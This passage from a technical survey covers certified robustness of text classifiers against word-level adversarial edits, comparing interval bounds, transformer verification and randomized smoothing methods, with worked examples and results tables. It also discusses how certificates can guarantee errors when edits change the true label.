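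Huang and colleagues, who studied character swaps as well as synonyms in 2019, built the cap on edits into the starting shape. Each edit displaces the embedded text, and they multiply every displacement by the cap $\delta$. Any text with $\delta$ edits is then an average of texts that each have one of these stretched displacements, so it lies inside the shape they span. After the first layer, the method uses intervals. With a cap of two, the toy review's lower limit would be 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.3, slightly below the true minimum of −0.2, because the shape allows for the worst edit twice.

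Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, handle caps on the number of edits for networks that read words in order. The user specifies the permitted edits in a small programming language, for example up to two synonym swaps and one duplicated word. Their method, ARC, keeps a separate box for each position and number of edits so far, containing every state the LSTM could be in. ARC computes the box for two edits by word 50 from two earlier boxes, one for two edits by word 49 (word 50 is unchanged) and one for one edit by word 49 (word 50 is edited). A 200-word review with a cap of two swaps needs about 600 boxes, compared with 1.3 million possible texts if each word has eight substitutes.

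This method depends on reading from left to right, so it doesn't apply to BERT, which reads all positions together. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extends it to transformers in which each word can attend only to earlier ones. Such proofs can cover insertions and deletions, which a fixed sequence of boxes can't represent because they change the text's length.

### Distances instead of lists

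Another way to avoid a fixed list of substitutes is to measure how far a word's embedding can move in any direction before the label changes. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) define the maximal safe radius as the distance in embedding space from a text to the nearest point with a different label, when only the embeddings of chosen words may change. A certified radius and Yang and colleagues' safe radius are instead numbers of edits.

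Computing the maximal safe radius exactly is NP-hard, so La Malfa and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds instead. A tree search over real words gives an upper bound whenever it finds a substitution that changes the prediction. For the lower bound, they use two existing verification tools, which bound each activation function above and below with straight lines and propagate these linear bounds through the network. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from interval propagation, which uses only constants.

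If the lower limit exceeds the diameter of the embedding space (the greatest distance between any two points in it), no word substituted at that position can flip the label. La Malfa and colleagues proved this for some IMDB reviews and a CNN with very small embeddings. It is therefore possible to prove robustness to any word, one position at a time, when the rest of the text contains enough evidence for the label.

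The guarantee weakens quickly as embeddings gain coordinates. On SST sentences, the average lower limit for one word was 27.8% of the diameter with five coordinates, 14.1% with ten, 2.3% with 25 and 0.2% with 100. The models with larger embeddings were partly less robust, since the tree search also found them easier to flip, but looser proofs may account for some of the drop. With 50-coordinate GloVe embeddings, a standard pretrained set, the average lower limit was 0.7% of the diameter and the average upper limit was 64.6%. Most of this gap comes from words for which the search found no flip, because their upper limit is counted as the full diameter. For the other 37% of words, the figures imply that the nearest flip found was about 5% of the diameter away.

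La Malfa and colleagues also report that LSTMs are less robust to changes in the first words of a text, and attribute this to early words influencing all later steps. However, they compared lower limits on robustness, and a change to the first word passes through the most steps of both the network and the proof, so either could produce the pattern.

### Transformers

Attention multiplies uncertain numbers together, and plain intervals give very loose bounds on the results. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for certifying transformers, which gives each unit a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the embeddings under attack. If two units both equal $z$, their bounds are both $z$, and subtracting them correctly gives 0.

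For a product $xy$ with $x \ge \ell_x$ and $y \ge \ell_y$, the expression $(x-\ell_x)(y-\ell_y)$ can't be negative. Multiplying it out gives a linear lower limit,

$$xy \;\ge\; \ell_y\,x + \ell_x\,y - \ell_x \ell_y,$$

and a similar argument gives an upper one. Shi and colleagues tested small transformers with four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers. The table shows how far one word's embedding could provably move on Yelp reviews, averaged over positions and over ten sentences of at most 32 words. The last column is the distance to the nearest real word that flips the label.

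| Layers | Plain intervals | Linear limits | Nearest word that flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each added layer shrinks the radius that plain interval propagation can certify by a factor of several hundred or more, while the distance to an actual change in prediction stays almost the same. The shrinking is therefore almost entirely due to looser bounds rather than deeper models being easier to fool. The radius certified with linear bounds also shrinks, from about half of the distance to a changed prediction with one layer to 7% with three.

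Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, replaced the linear limits with zonotopes and report average radii 28 times larger than the previous best. A zonotope, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it, describes each number as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns:

$$z = c + \sum_i g_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad -1 \le \varepsilon_i \le 1.$$

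The description records when two units depend on the same unknowns, so the terms they share cancel exactly when one is subtracted from the other. It is exact for affine layers but approximate for a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. Bonaert and colleagues also produced the first certificates for transformers on long texts in which every word may change to any of its synonyms. Jia and colleagues had handled this setting for smaller networks.

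*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), the newest work on text, improves the limits for products. When $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, Shi and colleagues' lower limit is 0 everywhere, which is exact at (0, 0) but too low by 1 at (1, 1). The alternative, $x + y - 1$, is exact at (1, 1) but too low by 1 at (0, 0). Liu, Zhang and Zhao blend the two limits and tune the blend for each product by gradient descent, stopping once the margin's lower limit is positive. Every blend is valid, so any certificate the search finds is correct, though a poor search may miss one.

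Liu and colleagues tested standard transformers with one to six layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers, and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. For a one-word change, the largest radius they could verify was about the same as Shi and colleagues' for the one-layer transformer, up to 3.6 times as large for the six-layer transformer, and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. Their baseline was the 2020 method, so these ratios don't show whether blending works better than zonotopes.

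Softmax is the other weak point, because Jia and colleagues' rule bounds each attention weight separately, without requiring the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two words each have a score between −1 and 1, and attention averages two values that both equal 10. Each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88, so the separate bounds allow an average anywhere from 2.4 to 17.6, even though the true average is always 10.

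*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of such an average when the values are fixed and each score has its own range. The paper proves that, for $K$ words sorted by value, only $K+1$ combinations of scores need checking. It also proves that no method can do better from the score ranges alone, so further progress requires tracking how the scores move together. On small attention models that tell handwritten zeros from ones, the method raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at one noise level, but nobody has yet shown a similar gain on text.

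These transformers are far smaller than the classifiers people use. BERT has twelve layers, and Shi and colleagues left it out because they judged large pretrained models too hard to certify tightly. Like Liu and colleagues, they also removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, so both groups' certificates apply to a modified architecture. Randomized smoothing can certify larger models because its proof uses only the classifier's predictions and doesn't require bounds to be propagated through the layers.

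## Certifying by random alteration: substitution, masking and deletion

Randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the original classifier (the base classifier) on each copy, and returns the most common label. It needs only the base classifier's labels, so the base classifier can have any size or design.

A proof is possible because changing a few words of a text changes the collection of altered copies only slightly. Suppose the program makes each copy of the toy review by choosing at random between "funny" and "amusing", "warm" and "tepid", and "film" and "movie". The program draws from the same eight texts whichever of them an attacker submits. The toy classifier labels six of them positive, so every version gets the same vote, 75% to 25%, and no allowed substitution can flip the result. But this means the vote labels all eight versions positive, which is wrong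 for "an amusing, tepid movie" if readers consider that a negative review.

Yang and colleagues found that BERT usually labels random versions of a review correctly even when a deliberate search can find an error. Smoothing takes a vote over random versions, which turns this good average accuracy into a worst-case guarantee against such a search. The vote has low sensitivity whatever the base classifier, but it certifies many texts only if the base classifier's answers are already fairly stable under random noise. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the base classifier alone.

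### Random synonyms

Real synonym lists overlap less neatly than those in the toy example, so a word and its substitute usually have different sets of random replacements. The first smoothing method for word substitutions, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, measures how much these sets have in common. Write $P_x$ for the random replacements of word $x$ and $S_x$ for its allowed substitutions. The smallest overlap an attacker can bring about at that word is

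$$q_x = \min_{x' \in S_x} \frac{|P_x \cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|}.$$

If two words each have 100 random replacements and share 90 of them, the random draws can be paired so that both texts receive the same replacement in 90% of copies. The votes then differ in at most 10% of copies. When the attacker changes several words, two paired copies are identical if the draws agree at every changed position, which has a probability equal to the product of the overlaps. For up to $R$ changes, the vote share of any class therefore moves by at most

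$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_j,$$

where $q_1,\dots,q_R$ are the $R$ smallest overlaps in the text. The predicted class can lose $q_X$ and its rival can gain $q_X$, so the label holds if the lead exceeds $2q_X$. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this bound from the vote shares alone, because some base classifier with the same shares would suffer the full shift.

The product shrinks quickly. If every overlap is 99%, $q_X$ passes 0.5 at the 69th changed word, and certification becomes impossible because no lead can exceed 1. Certifying a 200-word review against unlimited swaps therefore requires a perfect overlap for most of its words. SAFER gets this by grouping words through chains of synonyms, like those in the crude merging rule from the first section. If a chain links no more than 100 words, each word's random set is the whole group, so the overlap is 1. In a larger group,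 each word's random set contains only its 100 nearest members, which makes "good" less likely to turn into "terrible".

The size of the random sets matters a great deal. These are the results for a CNN on IMDB reviews in which the attacker may change every word:

| Largest random set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
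| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sets overlap too little, and large ones include words with other meanings. At the best setting, the CNN's certified accuracy is only 1.4 points above the 79.7% that Ye and colleagues obtained with interval training. The larger gain comes from being able to use BERT, which reached 87.4%. In the same study, ordinary BERT's accuracy was 91% on clean text and 20.1% under TextFooler.

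Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, also vote over random substitutions but limit the ratio between scores instead of the difference. Differential privacy is a technique for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record. A randomised procedure has this property at level $\varepsilon$ if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Their method, WordDP, treats the text as the database and its words as the records. It requires that up to $L$ swaps change the average score of each class by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The label $c$ then holds if

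$$\mathbb{E}[s_c] > e^{2\varepsilon}\,\max_{k\neq c}\mathbb{E}[s_k].$$

With two classes whose scores add up to 1, the winning class needs an average score above 0.73 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and above 0.88 for $\varepsilon = 1$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers this threshold but requires more randomness, which reduces accuracy.

The exact method is more likely to draw altered texts whose scores resemble the original's, but calculating the probabilities would require running the classifier on every allowed text. WordDP instead draws texts uniformly and weights their scores afterwards. Wang and colleagues report that this makes it more than 30 times as fast as the best earlier certified method. One step of the proof looks incomplete, because the standard guarantee requires the same set of candidates for the original and the altered text. If candidates must lie within $L$ swaps of the submitted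 text, the two sets differ whenever $L$ is smaller than the number of words.

### Hiding words

SAFER's guarantee covers only substitutes on the defender's list. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, remove the need for a list. Their method, RanMASK, replaces most of the words in each copy of the text with the mask token that BERT learned to fill in during pretraining. Its guarantee covers attacks that replace a limited number of words with anything, including misspellings.

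Suppose a text has $n$ words, each copy keeps $s$ of them, and the attacker changes $d$. Apply the same random choice of kept positions to the original and the altered text. If no changed word is among those kept, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. Of the $\binom{n}{s}$ possible choices, $\binom{n-d}{s}$ avoid all the changed words, so the chance that a copy contains at least one is

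$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

The predicted class can lose at most a share $\Delta$ of the votes, so the prediction cannot change if that class starts with more than $0.5 + \Delta$ of them.

Suppose two words change in a 20-word text. If each copy keeps two words, 153 of the 190 possible choices avoid the changes, so $\Delta = 0.195$ and a vote share above 0.695 is enough for a certificate. If each copy keeps ten words, only 43,758 of 184,756 choices avoid the changes. Most copies then contain at least one changed word, and $\Delta$ rises to 0.763. The class would need more than 126% of the votes, which is impossible, so a certificate would require separate evidence of how the changed words affect the base classifier.

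More generally, copies without a changed word must make up more than half of the total, since only their votes are certain to stay the same. This requires heavy masking, which lowers accuracy. The table shows RanMASK's results on AG-News with RoBERTa as the base classifier. The median radius is the number of changes that at least half of the test texts provably withstand. The last column, calculated from the formula for a 40-word text, is the largest radius possible when every copy votes correctly.

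| Words masked | Accuracy | Published median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 11 |

Masking does little harm to news topic classification, because many words in a story indicate the same topic. It does more harm to sentiment classification. On SST-2 sentences, accuracy falls from 92.4% with 20% of the words masked to 81.4% with 80% masked, and to 49.6% with 90% masked, which is no better than guessing. At 90%, most masked copies have lost the few words that express the opinion.

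The radii published for RanMASK seem to be one too high. With 40% of the words masked, a changed word stays visible in 60% of the copies, so the method can't certify even one change. Yet the reported median is 1. The printed algorithm raises the number of changes until the test fails and then returns the number that failed. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on AG-News in *CERT-ED* and found medians of 2, 4 and 4 at the three highest masking rates, where the original table has 3, 5 and 5. Zeng and colleagues report as their main result that more than half of AG-News texts withstand any five changed words and more than half of SST-2 sentences withstand any two, but the correct numbers are probably four and one.

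Masking also helps against actual attacks. TextFooler reduced ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on AG-News to 15.8%, but RanMASK's only to 55.1%. When RanMASK averaged the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, its accuracy under attack was 42.7%. Zeng and colleagues note that voting can mislead greedy attacks that rely on scores, so part of the 55.1% may be due to TextFooler searching less effectively.

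### How many copies are enough

A 200-word review has too many possible altered copies to classify them all, so the program estimates the vote from samples. It usually draws a small sample to choose the winning class and a larger, separate one to estimate that class's share of the votes. Using one sample for both would tend to exaggerate the share, because a class is more likely to be chosen when the sample happens to overrepresent its votes.

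A certificate needs a lower limit on the true share, not just an estimate. RanMASK uses the Clopper-Pearson method. If $k$ of $N$ copies vote for the class, the lower limit $\underline{p}$ is the share at which a result at least this good would occur with probability $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{N} \binom{N}{j}\,\underline{p}^{\,j}\,(1-\underline{p})^{N-j} = \alpha.$$

Suppose that 720 of 1,000 copies vote for the winning class and $\alpha$ is 0.001. The lower limit is about 0.67, which is too low for the 20-word example, where the class needed 0.695. If 7,200 of 10,000 copies vote for it, the limit rises to about 0.706 and the program can issue a certificate. The smoothed classifier is equally robust in both cases, and the limit rises only because the sample is larger. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a limit of just 0.93.

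The program may abstain if the two leading classes are nearly tied. A common rule is to check whether tosses of a fair coin could easily produce the same split of votes. They could easily produce 520 to 480, so the program returns no label, but they would hardly ever produce 560 to 440, so in that case it returns the winner. An abstention doesn't count towards certified accuracy.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses 100 copies to pick the class and 100,000 to bound its vote share, with $\alpha = 0.001$, and reports its results as certified with at least 99.9% confidence. For any one text, the random draw of copies has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate. The 99.9% isn't the rate at which attacks fail, because if the bound on the vote share is correct, an exact vote gives every text within the radius the same label, whichever one the attacker chooses.

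The error rate applies to each text separately. Zhang and colleagues used 500 texts in each test, so the expected number of false certificates per test is at most 0.5. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies and 95% confidence on 1,000 texts, which allows up to 50 false certificates on average. The actual number is probably much smaller, because a wrong limit produces a false certificate only if the true share is below the threshold.

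Smoothing is slow because the classifier has to process many altered copies of each text. Huang and colleagues took about 13 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor to certify one IMDB review with RanMASK, using 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate. Interval bounds take far less time to compute, though the networks involved are much smaller.

### Insertions, deletions and reordering

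A certificate that covers only substitutions does not apply if even one word is inserted. Text-CRS therefore treats every edit as a combination of changed embeddings and moved positions, and uses a different kind of noise for each type of edit.

| Edit | Random alteration | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Synonyms, with closer ones more likely | Sum of the substitutes' ranks in their lists |
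| Reordering | Shuffling words within groups | Total number of places moved |
| Insertion | Shuffling the whole text and adding noise to the embeddings | Places moved, and distance between embeddings |
| Deletion | Shuffling the whole text and blanking words | Places moved, and number of words deleted |

A substitution radius of 200 for a 50-word text, for example, means that every word may change to any of its four closest synonyms. If $p_A$ is a lower limit on the winner's share of the votes and $p_B$ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the radii for reordering and for the embedding part of an insertion are

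$$R_{\text{order}} = \lambda\,(p_A - p_B), \qquad R_{\text{insert}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of shuffling, $\sigma$ is the strength of the embedding noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 1$ and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the insertion radius is 2.33.

The table shows certified accuracy with BERT at the lowest noise level, on 500 texts from each collection.

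| Data | Ordinary BERT, clean | SAFER, substitution | Text-CRS, substitution | Text-CRS, reordering | Text-CRS, insertion | Text-CRS, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 93.7% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

These figures are close to clean accuracy, probably because a certificate of any size counts in the table. In Zhang and colleagues' plots, certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows. The gap between the two substitution methods on AG-News is four texts out of 500.

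Zhang and colleagues also report that Text-CRS has an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five attacks, 64 points above SAFER. They score SAFER as zero on the four attacks that insert, delete or reorder words, which it was not designed to certify against. Against TextFooler, the only substitution attack, Text-CRS averages 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%.

Huang and colleagues examined how many real edits the insertion and deletion radii cover. Deleting the first word of an $n$-word text moves each of the other $n-1$ words by one place and the resulting blank by $n-1$ places, for a total of $2(n-1)$. The largest possible radius for movement is $n$, so covering this deletion in a 40-word text would require a radius of 78, but the maximum is 40. They conclude that these certificates don't cover even one arbitrary insertion or deletion in texts of more than two words.

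This conclusion may be too harsh for deletions. If the program shuffles the whole text uniformly, every order of the same words produces the same collection of copies, so moving words can't affect the vote and the limit on movement is unnecessary. Insertions have a second limit, on embedding distance, which is harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 2 for BERT covers about 53% of random insertions from the five closest words and 11% from the fifty closest, so the certificate usually doesn't cover the insertion of an unrelated word.

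Deleting words at random handles all these edits with a simpler argument. RS-Del, a 2023 method for detecting malware, introduced the idea for two classes, and CERT-ED extends it to text and to any number of classes. The program deletes each word with probability $p$ and closes the gap, so the copies vary in length. If the attacker replaces $r$ words, a copy contains none of them with probability $p^r$. The winner's lead can therefore shrink by at most $2(1-p^r)$, and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius

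$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p}\!\left(1 - \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}\right)\right\rfloor.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a given number of edits, replacing words does the most damage, so a radius certified for replacements also covers insertions, deletions and any mixture of the three. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius is only 6 edits when the program deletes 90% of the words, and 13 when it deletes 95%.

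The table compares masking and deletion at 90%, again with RoBERTa. LUN and SatNews are collections for detecting unreliable and satirical news.

| Data (average length) | Ordinary accuracy | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK median radius | CERT-ED accuracy | CERT-ED median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (38 words) | 94.8% | 92.4% | 4 | 91.7% | 3 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5% | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
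| Spam-assassin (228) | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2% | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (385) | 94.2% | 92.1% | 4 | 93.2% | 5 |

RanMASK covers only replacements, so its certificate protects against fewer altered texts than a CERT-ED certificate of the same radius. On SatNews, CERT-ED certifies a set of texts up to ten billion times as large as the set RanMASK certifies at the same accuracy.

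The task matters more than the choice between masking and deletion. IMDB reviews and spam emails have almost the same average length, but half of the emails withstand six edits, while half of the reviews withstand only two. When the program deletes 99% of the words, leaving about two words of each email, the vote still classifies 84.2% of emails correctly, with a median radius of 25. On AG-News, the same setting leaves about two thirds of the copies empty, and accuracy falls to 25.1%, about the same as guessing at random among four topics.

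A large radius isn't always desirable. A sentiment classifier with a radius of 2 must keep its label when "great" becomes "terrible". If a short review's sentiment depends on that word, the classifier will mislabel either the original or the altered version.

Smoothing also makes accuracy under attack harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues gave each attack ten minutes and counted it as failed if it didn't finish. On SatNews, every run of Clare, an attack that can insert words, ran out of time against both RanMASK and CERT-ED, so their accuracy under attack equals their clean accuracy. On AG-News, RanMASK kept 77.3% accuracy under Clare and CERT-ED kept 67.9%, but CERT-ED answers faster, and the attack averaged 8,891 queries against it compared with 4,253 against RanMASK.

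### Large language models and an average in place of the worst case

Smoothing needs only labels, so it also works on language models offered through an online service. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to GPT-3.5. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words. The method then makes 1,000 copies in which synonyms replace some of these words, groups the copies by similarity of meaning, and counts votes only within the largest group. The average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG-News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK on the same shortened texts.

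These radii are estimates rather than guarantees, partly because of an approximation that RanMASK also uses. The masking bound counts every copy containing a changed word as a lost vote. Some of those copies were already voting for another class, so the true loss is at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the winner's share among the copies that keep a changed position. Both methods replace $\beta$ with the winner's overall share $p$, which lowers the required share from 0.695 to 0.621 in the 20-word example with two words kept.

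The replacement is valid if a copy's label doesn't depend on whether it keeps any of the changed positions, but attackers choose the words that matter most to the label. Suppose the winner has 65% of the votes, and 80.5% of the copies keep neither of two changed words. If the label is independent of the changed positions, those copies give the winner $0.65 \times 0.805$, or 52.3% of all votes, and the program issues a certificate. But if every copy that keeps either word votes for the winner, as might happen with "funny" and "warm", those copies supply 19.5 of the winner's 65 percentage points, and the others supply only 45.5. An attacker who flips the 19.5 points wins the vote, so the certificate is false.

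Zeng and colleagues checked the shortcut by choosing the changed positions at random, and found $\beta$ and $p$ almost equal. Random positions mostly hold unimportant words, so the check supports the shortcut on average but not in the worst case, which a certificate has to cover. Setting $\beta$ to 1 restores the proof but makes the radii smaller. For a few changes in a short text, the program could instead estimate the loss for every possible set of positions. A 20-word text has only 190 pairs of positions, though the confidence limits would have to allow for 190 estimates.

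Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CluCERT's certificate depends on the independence assumption, but the method has other gaps. The proof of the bound covers votes from all the copies, while the program counts only those in the largest group. If that group has 400 of the 1,000 copies, the 195 that contain a changed word could make up almost half of it. Changing one word may also alter which other words the language model keeps when it shortens the text, so a radius for the shortened text does not apply to the original.

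The synonym step also invalidates the argument that the original and attacked texts give identical copies when the changed words are hidden. RanMASK replaces every hidden word with the same marker, while CluCERT replaces it with a synonym, which depends on the word the attacker wrote. Wang and colleagues also report an average radius of 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Changing "three" to "five" in such a problem changes the correct answer, and no synonym of "five" will restore "three". The theorem covers this change, yet a model that solves both versions correctly will give different answers.

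## What a certificate leaves open, and how to report one

A certificate proves that the predicted label stays the same, so it guarantees a correct answer only if the true label stays the same too. Even substitutions from an ordinary synonym list can change the true label. If readers take "an amusing, tepid movie" as a complaint, the certificate for all eight versions of the toy classifier's review proves that the classifier mislabels that version.

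### When the proof guarantees an error

The clearest measurements of this problem come from images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels have values between 0 and 1. Many certificates for such images allow every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount. The researchers looked for changes within that limit that make a person see a different digit but leave the classifier's label unchanged.

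Their program took a test image, found the closest training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test image within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, 37% of the program's alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

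The researchers then tested a model proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave 96% of the program's 100 images their original label, but agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof is mathematically correct, but it relies on the false assumption that a change of 0.4 per pixel never alters the digit.

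Robust models did worse on these images than an ordinary network. When the program had altered an image enough to change the human label, the ordinary network matched the new label 51% of the time, and five robust models matched it between 8% and 27% of the time. These percentages are rough because they come from fewer than 40 images. But in a further experiment, the match with human labels fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to withstand larger changes, and even networks trained for limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

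A network can have this fault and still score well on the test set, because the test set contains almost no images that lie between two digits. The network can then rely on clues that work only within the dataset. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and remains one after small changes to every pixel, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

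A better limit is hard to find. Ideally, a distance measure would place every input with the original's true label closer to it than any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because it could be used to label each new input by its nearest known example. Counting changed words falls well short of this ideal. A radius of 1 includes replacing "great" with "terrible", which reverses the meaning, while a radius of 9 excludes a harmless rewording with ten synonyms.

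### Texts that should change the answer

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether training against synonym swaps has the same side effect in text. They used two sentence-pair tasks in which replacing one word with its opposite usually changes the true label. On QQP the classifier decides whether two questions are duplicates, and on MNLI whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their attack replaces one word with an antonym and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. For example, BERT classified "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of a question about the difference between them, with 97.6% confidence.

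The table gives their results for BERT. SAFER, which Ye and colleagues introduced, trains with random synonyms, and A2T trains on the output of an attack. Balanced training is Chen and colleagues' own method.

| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| MNLI | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
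| MNLI | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| MNLI | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| QQP | Ordinary | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| QQP | A2T | 90.7% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| QQP | SAFER | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| QQP | Balanced | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER makes BERT much harder to fool with synonyms but somewhat easier to fool with antonyms. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so the usual test would not reveal the added vulnerability to antonyms. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a general trade-off, but the A2T results don't fit that explanation very well. A2T reduced the success of synonym attacks on both tasks without making BERT more vulnerable to antonyms, though for RoBERTa the antonym figures rose by one or two points. SAFER's word lists may be part of the cause. They came from neighbours in ordinary GloVe embeddings, which often place opposites close together, so the training may have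 directly taught BERT to ignore some antonym substitutions. In a further test that added or removed "not", SAFER made models more vulnerable on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

Ordinary training can also leave a model too stable. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues studied this problem in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), using models that answer questions about a passage or report that the passage has no answer. One passage describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline became after the Spanish attack, and with 99% probability when the question named Robert Oppenheimer instead of Fort Caroline.

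The attack replaces names in the question with other names of the same type, and succeeds if the model becomes more confident in its old answer. It succeeded on 54.7% of the questions. The researchers inspected 100 of the altered questions and found that 84% needed a different answer or had none, so the attack exposed a real mistake on roughly 46% of all the questions. It succeeded less often against RoBERTa, at 34.5%.

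### Proving that a model responds

Interval bounds can also certify a limit on this kind of insensitivity. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) requires that deleting words from a premise never make a model more confident in its prediction. This is a modest requirement, though deleting a word like "somewhat" could reasonably raise confidence. An attention model with ordinary training rarely met it. On a fifth of the SNLI test pairs, the researchers could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence.

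The proof computes an upper limit on the model's confidence over all possible deletions and compares that limit with the confidence on the full text. Training on this limit raised the share of SNLI pairs that were both correct and verified from 2.8% to 18.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.2% to 75.5%. On MNLI the verified share rose from 7.8% to 17.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 60% to 45%, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing.

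Loose bounds explain little of the interval-trained model's low verified share. When the researchers tried every deletion for SNLI premises of up to 12 tokens, that model met the requirement on 20.7% of pairs, and the proof covered nearly all of those. A model trained on violations found by a search met the requirement on 31.9%, but the proof covered only 5.1%. Someone comparing only certified shares would therefore choose the interval-trained model, even though it meets the requirement less often.

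### Replies to the problem

A good classifier ignores edits that preserve the true label and responds to those that change it, so reducing sensitivity everywhere is the wrong aim. A certificate covers only the first requirement. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label and therefore earns a certificate everywhere.

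One response is to certify smaller sets. Leaving doubtful synonyms out of the lists reduces the number of certificates that guarantee errors, but it also covers fewer real attacks. This works better with word lists than with a general distance, because a list can include "movie" for "film" and leave out "tepid" for "warm", however close their embeddings are. Some caution is still warranted, because Tramèr and colleagues found that training for small limits also made their networks too stable.

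People could check the lists, or a sample of the texts that the lists allow. If they read 300 randomly chosen versions of a review and found that none changed the label, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all versions do. For a review with $10^{31}$ versions, that still leaves room for up to $10^{29}$ that change the label. Sampling can therefore expose a bad list, but it can't prove that the label holds for every version the certificate covers.

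Training on pairs with different labels addresses the stubbornness directly. Chen and colleagues' balanced training pulls the internal representation of a text towards versions with synonyms and pushes it away from versions with antonyms. If $d$ is the distance between representations, $x_s$ the synonym version and $x_a$ the antonym version, the added loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_s) + m - d(x,x_a)\big),$$

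which is zero once the antonym version is farther away than the synonym version by at least $m$. On MNLI this cut the antonym attack's success from 57% to 34%, but synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as after SAFER training. The method also depends on replacements that reliably change the label, which is why Chen and colleagues kept to sentence pairs.

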